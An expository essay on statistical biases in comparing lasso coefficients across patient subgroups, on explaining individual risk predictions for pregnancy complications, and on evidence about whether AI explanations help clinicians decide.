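An ordinary p-value assumes that the analyst chose the code before seeing the data. Suppose 100 independent codes have no effect and the lasso keeps only the one with the strongest association in the data. Half the time, that code's p-value in an ordinary regression will be below 0.007 because it is the smallest of 100.

The estimate will also be too large. If a code has a true coefficient of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2, and the lasso keeps it only when the unpenalised estimate is above 0.4, the unpenalised estimates that meet this threshold will average about 0.5. Refitting the selected codes without a penalty removes the shrinkage but not this bias, because the refit uses the same data that selected them. Comparing subgroups can double the bias, because an analyst who picks codes with high coefficients in one subgroup and low coefficients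 in another tends to pick those with chance errors in opposite directions.

Sample splitting is the simplest remedy. The analyst randomly splits each subgroup's patients in half, runs a lasso for each subgroup on the first half, and pools the codes that any lasso kept. She then fits all the pooled codes in every subgroup on the second half, without a penalty, and compares the coefficients. Every subgroup's model needs the same codes because a code's coefficient depends on which other codes are in the model. The final estimates use only half the events, so their standard errors are about 40% larger.

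Another approach uses all the data and corrects for the selection mathematically. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (2013) derives intervals that are valid given the features the lasso selected. Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues extend the idea to every step at which features enter or leave the model in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (2014). However, these intervals are for the coefficients in the selected model. If the lasso selects different codes in two subgroups, the coefficients have different meanings and their difference is hard to interpret.

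The debiased lasso avoids this difficulty by adding back an estimate of what the penalty removed. This gives a coefficient and a standard error for every code, including those the lasso dropped. The analyst can then use the formula above for the difference between subgroups.

In *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models*, Schemet and Friedrich-Welz (2026) compared the three remedies on simulated survival data with 75 to 800 patients and up to 50 variables. With about 300 patients or more, the 90% intervals from sample splitting and the debiased lasso generally contained the true value about 90% of the time. The exact method gave the widest intervals, but they missed the true value too often when cross-validation had chosen the penalty. The method's theory requires a penalty fixed in advance, but few analysts have one.

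The debiased lasso did best overall in the simulations, but it may not do as well on insurance claims. Nearly all claims features are yes/no codes, and in real breast cancer data the method's confidence intervals were much wider for yes/no and ordinal variables than for continuous ones. Sample splitting produced too many false positives with 75 patients, when each half has only 37 or 38, and showed a similar pattern with 100 and 200. A subgroup of 89 women is too small for any of these methods to give reliable results.

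The best protection against chance findings is to test the differences on new patients, such as next year's members. The team writes down a handful of differences and their directions, then tests only those. But the test won't reveal a bias caused by how the team defined the subgroups, because the new data will have the same bias.

### Index event bias

Defining subgroups by past disease can create a bias of this kind, like the one that could make obesity look less harmful among women with diabetes. To see how large it can be, take two independent risk factors, A and B, each present in 10% of patients. The past disease occurs in 5% of patients with neither factor, 45% of those with one and 85% of those with both. The risk of the outcome is $0.10 + 0.20A + 0.30B$, whether or not the patient has had the disease, and nobody has recorded B. Of 10,000 patients:

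| Risk factors | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 405 | 7,695 |
| A only | 405 | 495 |
| B only | 405 | 495 |
| Both | 85 | 15 |

Among patients with a history, 85 of the 490 who have A also have B (17%), compared with 405 of the 810 who don't have A (50%). The risk is therefore $0.30 + 0.30 \times 0.17 = 0.35$ for those with A and $0.10 + 0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.25$ for those without A. A appears to add 0.10 to the risk, half its true effect.

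The same pattern is weaker in patients without a history. B is present in 2.9% of those with A and 6.0% of those without A, so their risks are 0.309 and 0.118 respectively. A therefore appears to add 0.19.

Epidemiologists call this index event bias, which Dahabreh and Kent described in 2011. An analyst who saw 0.19 and 0.10 would conclude that A matters about half as much once a patient has had the disease. With 10,000 patients, the test for a difference would typically give a p-value of about 0.008, and the difference would probably appear again in next year's data. The associations do differ, but removing A would lower the risk by 0.20 in both subgroups.

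The past disease also looks harmful. Among patients without A, the risk is 0.25 for those with a history of the disease and 0.12 for the others, although in this example the disease does not affect the outcome. It helps predict the outcome because it is a proxy for B. If the record included B and the model accounted for it, A's estimated effect would be 0.20 in both subgroups.

Analysts may overlook the bias in the subgroup without a history because those patients seem unselected. *Cohort and Case–Control Studies* gives the example of a study restricted to people who have never lost a tooth. Gum disease and tooth decay both cause tooth loss, so among people with all their teeth, each can seem to protect against the other.

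The strength of the association that selection creates between two causes depends on how the causes combine to affect selection. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) shows that the bias in the association between two variables is proportional to their interaction in a model of the log probability of selection. If A and B each tripled the chance of past disease, from 5% with neither factor to 15% with one and 45% with both, they would remain independent among patients with a history of the disease but would be somewhat associated among patients without one.

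This pattern occurs in real patients. According to *RoPE Score Detail*, about a quarter of adults have a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, and having one is unrelated to the usual risk factors for vascular disease. Among patients with an unexplained stroke, however, having one is strongly associated with not having those risk factors.

In *Index event bias*, Smits, van Kuijk and colleagues (2013) note that well-established risk factors often seem to have little influence on whether a disease recurs, and show with a numerical example that this bias can be the reason. All three clotting shortages in the table above had lower odds ratios for recurrent clots than for first clots, as expected from this bias, but the intervals are too wide to tell whether the difference is real.

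Wiegrebe, Piller and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-state Models For Disease Histories Based On Longitudinal Data*, looked for index event bias in 142,667 UK Biobank participants. They studied a genetic variant that raises the risk of developing kidney disease (coefficient 0.284, standard error 0.025). Among people who already had mild disease, the variant seemed to protect against severe disease (coefficient −0.121, standard error 0.090). After adjustment for diabetes, smoking and other risk factors, the coefficient became 0.045 (standard error 0.100). Wiegrebe and colleagues attribute the apparent protection to index event bias.

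They may be right, but the apparent protection could have been due to chance from the start. Almost all the change came from adjusting for urine albumin, which is a sign of kidney damage and so may be part of the disease rather than a separate cause. Even after adjustment, the effect on developing the disease exceeded the effect on its progression by about 2.3 standard errors, so the variant may in fact matter more for onset.

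The size of the bias varies between diseases. *Adjustment for index event bias in genome-wide association studies of subsequent events* found little of it in Crohn's disease. In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs, the bias appeared large enough to reverse a genetic effect on survival.

An analyst who can't measure B can still calculate how strongly it would have to be related to the measured variables to fully explain the difference between subgroups. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) shows how to do this and gives simple formulas for the largest possible bias under assumed strengths for those relationships. If a factor no stronger than obesity or smoking would be enough, the difference between subgroups is not good evidence of a difference in effects.

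### Coefficients that change when the effect doesn't

Logistic coefficients are hard to compare even without this bias. Suppose A multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by four, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1.39. In the first subgroup, all patients have a risk of 20% without A and 50% with it.

The second subgroup is an equal mix of two kinds of patients who look the same in the record, and A is equally common in both. For one kind, A raises the risk from 5.9% to 20%, and for the other, from 50% to 80%. Each increase multiplies the odds by four. But averaged over the subgroup, the risk rises from 27.9% to 50%, which is an odds ratio of only 2.6 and a coefficient of 0.95.

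An odds ratio for a mixed group is generally closer to 1 than the odds ratios for the kinds of patients in it, even without confounding. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. The more a subgroup's risks vary because of factors the model omits, the smaller its coefficients will be. The models for survival times have a similar problem. In simulations by Wiegrebe and colleagues, omitting an independent risk factor lowered the estimate of a true effect of 0.6 on the onset of a disease to as little as 0.54. The estimate of the same effect on progression fell to as little as 0.48, because index event bias lowered it further.

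When one subgroup has more unexplained variation than another, all its coefficients tend to shrink by a similar factor. If one subgroup's coefficients are all about two thirds of another's, a difference in unexplained variation is a more likely explanation than dozens of separate differences in effect. This shrinkage also has little effect on the order of the predictor list.

Comparing changes in risk avoids the problem. In the mixed subgroup, the overall increase of 22.1 percentage points is the average of 14.1 and 30. To estimate the increase from a fitted model, the analyst predicts each patient's risk with the code set to 1 and then to 0, and averages the differences.

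The change in risk produced by a given odds ratio depends on the starting risk. Multiplying the odds by four raises a 2% risk to 7.5% and a 50% risk to 80%. Whether an effect is the same in two subgroups therefore depends on whether it is measured as an odds ratio or as a change in risk. In the index event example, A always adds 20 percentage points, but its odds ratio is 3.9 in patients without B and 2.25 in those with it. The pregnancy subgroups have very different complication rates, so a claim that an effect differs between them should specify the scale, and preferably give the result on both.

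### The same code can mean different things

A diagnosis code requires a doctor to look for the condition and record it, and doctors look more often in patients they already know to be ill. In the UK Biobank data, the median time between kidney tests was 1.46 years for people with healthy kidneys, 0.68 years for those with mild disease and 0.27 years for those with severe disease.

Suppose half of all cases of a heart condition are mild, with a 20% risk of a later complication, and half are severe, with a 50% risk. People without the condition have a 10% risk. Patients with diabetes have a yearly test that finds every case, so those with a code for the condition have an average risk of 35%. Other patients have the test only if they have symptoms, so it finds only the severe cases, and those with the code have a 50% risk. The code gets a larger coefficient in the model for patients without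 diabetes, although the condition is equally dangerous in both groups.

What a test code means can differ even more between subgroups. A glucose test is routine for a woman with diabetes, but for a woman with no history of diabetes it may mean that her doctor suspected something, so the code can predict a complication even when the result was normal. Frequent testing also finds more outcomes, which can make a subgroup's risk look higher than it is.

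If the data include test results, these are therefore easier to compare across subgroups than diagnosis codes. If they don't, the analyst can check whether a difference persists among patients who had the test, although restricting the analysis this way selects patients again. Wiegrebe and colleagues suggest adding the number of visits or the average time between visits to the model.

### Predictors, causes and things a nurse can change

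A code can pass all these checks without being a cause of the outcome, and some causes, such as age, cannot be changed. These invented entries from a predictor list show why a nurse needs to know the difference.

| Entry | Would changing it lower the risk? | What a nurse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose test ordered | No, it only records a doctor's concern | Look up the result |
| Age over 40 | Nobody can change it | Suggest closer monitoring |
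| Insulin prescription | No, stopping it could be dangerous | Check that she can get and use it |
| Blood-pressure tablets not refilled | Possibly, if she still needs them | Ask why, and tell her doctor |

The insulin prescription could have the largest coefficient of the four, because the women prescribed insulin have more serious diabetes. A reader who took the list as a set of harmful things to remove would wrongly conclude that these women should stop taking insulin.

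Even if every entry were a cause, ranking the coefficients as comparable effects would still be the Table 2 fallacy. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named it after the table in many medical papers that lists adjusted results for every variable in a model. Their example is a study that adjusts for smoking and age to test whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. They assume that age affects smoking and that both affect the chance of infection.

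Under those assumptions, the HIV coefficient measures the total effect of infection. The smoking and age coefficients measure only partial effects, like the 3 points for obesity in a model that includes diabetes codes.

If an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke, the HIV coefficient is still correct, but part of the smoking coefficient reflects the effect of that factor. The age coefficient is also wrong, because adjusting for smoking creates an association between age and the unmeasured factor, just as selecting on past disease creates one between A and B.

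Westreich and Greenland apply the same reasoning to interactions. The effect of HIV could really differ between smokers and non-smokers, but only because an unmeasured factor is more common in one group. In that case, giving up smoking would not change the effect of HIV. Likewise, if obesity has a stronger effect in women with past diabetes, the diabetes may not be the reason.

They recommend reporting results only for the exposure the study set out to examine, or fitting a separate model for each variable of interest. A lasso's predictor list has no main exposure, because the lasso selected every code for helping prediction. There is therefore no reason to expect the model to adjust for the right variables to give any coefficient a causal reading. A team that wants to know whether treating a condition would help women with diabetes needs a study designed for that question.

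### A checklist for reviewers

- **Difference:** Is there a confidence interval for each claimed difference, or only two lists?
- **Same model:** Did the analysts compare coefficients from models with the same codes and no penalty?
- **Number of tests:** How many codes and pairs of subgroups did they compare, and did they correct for that number?
- **Fresh data:** Did they test the differences on patients whose data played no part in choosing the codes?
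- **Selection:** Could an unrecorded cause of the past disease also affect the outcome, and how strong would it have to be to explain the difference?
- **Scale:** Does the difference appear in risks as well as odds ratios?
- **Testing:** Do doctors test for the condition equally often in each subgroup?
- **Wording:** Do the conclusions claim that a code predicts the outcome, causes it, or is worth trying to change?

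## Explaining one patient's prediction

A nurse deciding whether to call a woman needs to know which entries in that woman's record raised or lowered her predicted risk. Software can list them in six steps.

1. Assign her to a subgroup, using only codes dated before the prediction.
2. Multiply each coefficient, on the 0/1 scale, by her value for that feature to get its contribution to her score.
3. Subtract a baseline, either zero or the average contribution in her subgroup.
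4. Add up the contributions of codes that record the same condition.
5. Sort the conditions by absolute size and show the top few, with their signs and sizes.
6. Label every number with the model that produced it.

A baseline of zero compares her with an empty record, so a code she doesn't have contributes nothing. With the subgroup average as the baseline, feature $j$ contributes

$$\beta_j\,(x_j - \bar x_j)$$

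where $\bar x_j$ is the share of the subgroup with the code. These contributions add up to the difference between her score and the subgroup's average score. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, gives the same numbers for a linear model if it treats the features as independent and uses the subgroup for comparison.

Using the average as the baseline also subtracts the history a patient shares with the rest of her subgroup. Suppose diabetes codes add 1.5 to the average score in the diabetes subgroup and 1.8 to one woman's score. Her list shows only the difference, 0.3. However, absent codes now count as reasons too, which may puzzle a nurse.

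### A woman with no history

An invented patient has no history of diabetes or hypertension and has not given birth before. Her record contains codes for raised glucose, obesity, polycystic ovary syndrome and a prescription for low-dose aspirin, which doctors give to women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. The table gives the contributions to her prediction in both models.

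| Condition | Share of subgroup | Global, from zero | Global, from average | Subgroup, from zero | Subgroup, from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised glucose | 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Polycystic ovary syndrome | 5% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Obesity | 20% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Earlier uncomplicated birth (absent) | 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Aspirin prescription | 5% | −0.20 | −0.19 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
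| Total | | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.60 | 1.65 |

Her risk is 45% in the global model, which has an intercept of −1.7, and 50% in the subgroup model, which has an intercept of −1.6. The two risks are similar, but her features contribute to them differently. Most women with an aspirin prescription have a history of hypertension, so the global aspirin coefficient mainly reflects those women, among whom aspirin is associated with better-managed pregnancies in this example. In women without a history of hypertension, the prescription is a sign that a doctor was already worried. The subgroup lasso also dropped polycystic ovary syndrome.

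Contributions to a score mean little to most nurses. Changes in risk are more familiar, but the changes for individual codes don't sum to their combined effect. Removing each of her four codes separately lowers her predicted risk by a total of 34 percentage points, counting the rise when the aspirin code is removed, while removing all four together lowers it by 30. Such figures can also be misread. Without the glucose code, the global model would put her risk at 25%, which someone might take as the risk she could expect after treatment. Showing the contributions as bars, next to a single figure for the risk, avoids the first problem and makes the second less likely.

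In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 interview study, heart-care staff compared three kinds of explanation for an early-warning system. They liked SHAP best, but no single kind met all their needs. They wanted a simple display with more detail on request.

### When the reasons come from another model

Suppose the screen shows the global model's 45% beside the subgroup model's reasons, as the pregnancy system would. Aspirin appears as a reason for the high risk, although it lowered the global model's prediction. Polycystic ovary syndrome is missing, although it is the second-largest reason in the global model when measured from the average. Mozannar and colleagues describe their evidence as the codes with the most effect on the model's prediction, but for complications they take those codes from a model that didn't make the prediction.

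Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to separate explanation models in general. An explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong for some patients. If an explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust any of its explanations.

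Two models can make nearly the same predictions using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model that included race to its scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that it may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call models fitted to another model's predictions "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and points out that anyone looking for faults has to check both models.

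The objection is even stronger against the GROUP-Lasso models, which don't summarize the global model's predictions at all because the researchers fitted them to the women's outcomes instead. Rudin mainly criticizes models that are too complicated to understand, but the global model here is a lasso, so each feature's contribution to a prediction is simple to calculate exactly. The researchers could have used those contributions to explain the pregnancy system's predictions faithfully, but they used a different explanation.

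The best reply is that the nurse wants to know what might go wrong in this pregnancy, not to audit the model. The subgroup list is extra evidence for her decision, much like a second test result. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, similarly distinguishes helping people weigh the evidence themselves from helping them understand the AI system.

This is a reasonable defence of showing the list, but not of calling it the reason for the prediction. It also requires the list to be good evidence in its own right. The pregnancy study's list for women with no history does not meet that standard, because its model ranked them little better than chance. The list is also not independent evidence, since both models were trained on many of the same patients and use the same codes. A nurse who takes agreement between the models as confirmation would be counting some of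 the evidence twice.

Nurses sometimes need to audit a prediction. If a clerk entered polycystic ovary syndrome in the hypothetical woman's record by mistake, her risk in the global model should be 35%, not 45%. A nurse who sees only the subgroup list has no reason to check that entry.

### Three honest designs

A team can avoid the mismatch by using the subgroup model for both the prediction and the reasons. This makes sense if the subgroup model ranks its patients at least as well as the global one, as it did for heart surgery patients in the kidney-injury study. In the pregnancy data, this approach would have ranked patients worse in every subgroup. The team also needs to calibrate the models carefully, because nurses will compare a 30% risk from one with a 30% risk from another. The team could also get matching predictions and reasons from a model that shares information between subgroups.

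The second option is to use the global model for both. This takes the least work to build and check, and the average baseline removes most of the unneeded entries about known history from the list. But any coefficient distorted by dilution or cancellation, such as the one for aspirin, also distorts the list.

Showing both models' reasons, with labels, keeps the better ranking and adds what the subgroup model found. The invented woman's screen might read:

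- **Risk of a complication:** 45% (model for all women).
- **Main reasons for this figure:** raised glucose, polycystic ovary syndrome, obesity. Aspirin lowered it.
- **Also associated with complications in women with no history:** an aspirin prescription. This did not raise the 45%.

The last line is awkward, and a nurse may reasonably ask why the two models disagree about aspirin. The team should add such a line only for differences that have been confirmed on new patients, and there will usually be very few of these. For most teams, the global model alone is the sensible starting point.

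### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches the model that made the prediction. Three checks on test patients, done separately in each subgroup, show how much a subgroup list differs from the global model.

The first is rank agreement, which the analyst measures with the Spearman correlation between patients' global scores and their subgroup scores. It is 1 if both scores rank the patients in the same order. In the pregnancy data, the orders must differ for women with no history, because the two models have AUROCs of 0.667 and 0.596. Among all pairs of one woman who had a complication and one who didn't, the two models must order at least 7% differently.

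High rank agreement isn't enough, for the reason Rudin gives, so the analyst should also count how many of the listed features have the same sign in the global model. A feature with a global coefficient of zero should count as a mismatch. For the invented woman, the subgroup model's list, with contributions measured from the average, contains glucose, obesity, aspirin and the absence of an earlier birth. Three of these four have the same sign in both models.

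The third check sets the listed features to their subgroup averages and recalculates the global score. This patient's score was 1.52 above the average, and the check lowers it by 1.14. The remaining 0.38 is the contribution of polycystic ovary syndrome. A drop that is small relative to the 1.52 would mean that the list leaves out much of what made this patient's predicted risk unusual.

None of these checks has a standard pass mark. One benchmark is how well two versions of the global model agree when each is refit on resampled patients. A subgroup list that agrees with the global model about that well probably adds little. A subgroup model with perfect fidelity would be unnecessary, and any effect it corrects will lower its fidelity. The checks therefore can't establish whether the list is useful, but they do show whether "reasons for this prediction" is an acceptable label for it.

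### When predictions and explanations change separately

Fidelity can also differ between groups of patients. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) cite two earlier studies that found such gaps and ask whether giving a model personal information improves its predictions and explanations for everyone.

They compare a generic model $h_0$ with a personalized model $h_p$, which also receives attributes such as age group and race. Let $C(h,s)$ be the cost, or average error, of model $h$ in group $s$. The benefit to that group is

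$$C(h_0, s) - C(h_p, s)$$

and the overall benefit $\gamma$ is the smallest benefit to any group, so a positive $\gamma$ means that every group gains. For predictions, the cost can be the share of patients the model gets wrong. For explanations, Cornelis and colleagues use two costs, both based on the features that an explanation method ranks highest:

- **Sufficiency:** keep only the top features and count how many predictions change. Fewer changes are better.
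- **Incomprehensiveness:** remove the top features and count how many predictions change. More changes are better, because they mean the features mattered, so the cost is minus this number.

They prove that explanations can improve while predictions stay the same. In their example, two independent measurements lie between −½ and ½, and the outcome is "yes" if their sum is positive. The personal attribute equals the outcome. Both models are always right, but the generic model needs both measurements and gets a quarter of patients wrong if one is set to zero. The personalized model needs only the attribute. The benefit of personalization is therefore zero for prediction and 0.25 for sufficiency.

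A second theorem shows that explanations can get worse while predictions stay the same. Suppose X-ray findings already identify pneumonia perfectly. If a personalized model also uses the white cell count, the explanation may divide the importance between the two, and removing one of them changes fewer predictions. A third theorem shows that explanations can improve for one group and get worse for another, again with no change in accuracy.

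Cornelis and colleagues found one case where a group that gains nothing on either explanation measure also gains nothing in prediction. In that case, the outcome is a sum of independent effects plus noise, and both models are the best possible. Insurance codes are far from independent, so this result offers little reassurance about subgroup lassos.

The main experiment used neural networks to predict whether intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. The table gives the benefit of adding age and race, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the personalized model did better.

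| Group | Test patients | Prediction | Sufficiency | Incomprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, 45 and over | 8,443 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −2.3 |
| White, under 45 | 1,146 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Non-white, 45 and over | 3,052 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Non-white, under 45 | 696 | −2.2 | 0.7 | 5.6 |

Younger non-white patients got worse predictions and better explanations. But 2.2 points is only 15 patients in that group, so these differences may be due to chance. The small number of patients is a clearer problem in a smaller heart disease dataset, where explanations got 14 points worse by one measure for women under 45. The published figures imply that this was one patient out of seven.

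Much of the paper is about how large a group must be before anyone can detect a benefit. It defines a test's error as the average of its false-positive and false-negative rates, so guessing gives 50%. With $k$ yes/no attributes and equal groups, keeping the worst-case error below $v$ for a yes/no prediction requires at least

$$m = \frac{\log\!\big(1 + 4\cdot 2^k(1-2v)^2\big)}{\log(1+\epsilon^2)}$$

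patients per group, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest benefit worth detecting. Two attributes, such as histories of diabetes and hypertension, give four groups. To detect a five-point benefit with an error of 25%, which is a lenient standard, each group needs at least 645 test patients. A one-point benefit needs about 16,100. Three of the four pregnancy subgroups had 210 test women or fewer.

These numbers are too pessimistic for many real comparisons. The formula assumes the worst case, in which exactly one of the two models is right for every patient. Usually both are right or both are wrong. If they disagree for only a fifth of patients, the same derivation replaces $\epsilon^2$ with $\epsilon^2/0.2$, and the minimum number of patients for a five-point benefit falls to about 130. That is still more than the 62 and 37 women in the test data for the two smallest pregnancy subgroups.

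The formula also gives only a necessary condition. When the networks predicted the length of stay in days, the smallest benefit to any group was 0.0021, just above the threshold of 0.002. Cornelis and colleagues accept this as a real benefit because their bound on the error was below 5%. But a low bound means only that a reliable test might exist, not that their rule of accepting any estimate above the threshold is reliable.

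### Do explanations help clinicians decide?

Even a faithful explanation could lead a nurse to accept bad advice. Testing for this requires separating the cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did in a November 2026 experiment with written explanations. When the AI was right, explanations raised the share of participants who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. These results are consistent with explanations simply making people follow the AI more often, and the paper warns against treating them as evidence of better judgement.

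*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments on skin diagnosis. Each participant saw 12 images with the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one kind of explanation: a heat map, similar images, or text written by a language model. In the first experiment, 623 lay people had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images.

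| Change in lay people's accuracy (percentage points) | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation increased both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. At those rates, the written explanation helps overall only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

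In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians gave a diagnosis from the image. Their accuracy without help was 11.5%, and AI advice raised it by 21.5 points on average. The prediction alone gave the largest gain and the written explanation the smallest. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT, reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. However, accuracy with the written explanation was only 8.1 points lower than with the prediction alone, and the difference wasn't significant (95% interval from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher).

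Xu and colleagues also describe the physicians as resilient because wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, but physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. Low accuracy weakens the study's measure of deference too, because it counts physicians as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong on two or three images per physician, so a physician who ignored it completely and was right 11.5% of the time would be counted as deferential about three times in four.

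None of these explanations is a ranked list of features. The closest test is in an older paper, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. In it, 86 intensive care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. They saw either no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a simple display of feature importance. The AI's advice changed their prescriptions, but adding feature importance didn't increase its influence. The doctors' own reports of how useful the explanations were didn't predict whether the explanations affected them, which is a reason to be cautious about the pregnancy nurses' favourable comments.

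Smaller studies are no more encouraging. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without AI, with AI doses, and with AI doses and explanations. Their accuracy improved slightly, but not significantly. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians followed a model's predictions about hospital admission 86% of the time on average, and relied on it too much when it was wrong. The cases it got wrong seemed to be harder, so the explanations may not have caused the overreliance. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) found that physicians spent more time looking at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but didn't spend more time looking at the explanations for it.

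Some studies have found that explanations help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave physicians radiology cases with advice from a language model. Step-by-step explanations of the model's reasoning improved the physicians' performance by 7.2 percentage points over the same model's output without an explanation (P = 0.040). The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations improved overall performance at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. A list of five codes gives a physician much less to check than step-by-step reasoning does.

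The evidence that bad advice does harm is stronger than the evidence that explanations help. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. A feature list alone is unlikely to protect a nurse from a wrong prediction.

### A fair trial of subgroup lists

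To test the value of splitting patients, which the nurse study couldn't do, a trial would give nurses real records under five conditions:

1. The record, with any known history of diabetes or hypertension on display.
2. The same screen plus the global model's risk.
3. The risk plus the global model's reasons, with known history on one line.
4. The risk plus the subgroup list, labelled as coming from a different model.
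5. The risk plus highlights on the same number of codes, picked at random from the record.

Comparing the third and fourth conditions tests the subgroup models. Comparing the third and fifth tests whether nurses benefit from the global model's choice of codes or just from seeing fewer codes. Each nurse should work under every condition, in random order, without seeing any patient twice.

The main outcome should be the decision to call. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* that risk predictions made clinicians' forecasts more accurate without changing key decisions about care. The researchers should separately report how often nurses accept correct predictions, how often they reject wrong ones, and how long they take. They should also include the model's errors at the rate they occur in practice,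 or reweight the results to match that rate, because an explanation that increases trust looks better when the model is usually right.

Nurses should record a first judgement before they see the model's output. In Xu and colleagues' study, showing physicians the AI's advice first raised the share classed as deferential by 19 percentage points when the advice came with a written explanation. Recording a first judgement also shows which decisions the list changed.

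Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting an improvement from 70% to 75% correct takes about 1,250 independent judgements per condition, and the nurse study had 36. At 50 seconds each, roughly the pace in the earlier pregnancy-detection test, those judgements would take 17 hours per condition. Judgements by the same nurse aren't fully independent, so the trial needs many nurses as well as many records. Concentrating on women whose global and subgroup lists differ can save effort, because the third and fourth conditions would look nearly the same for everyone else.
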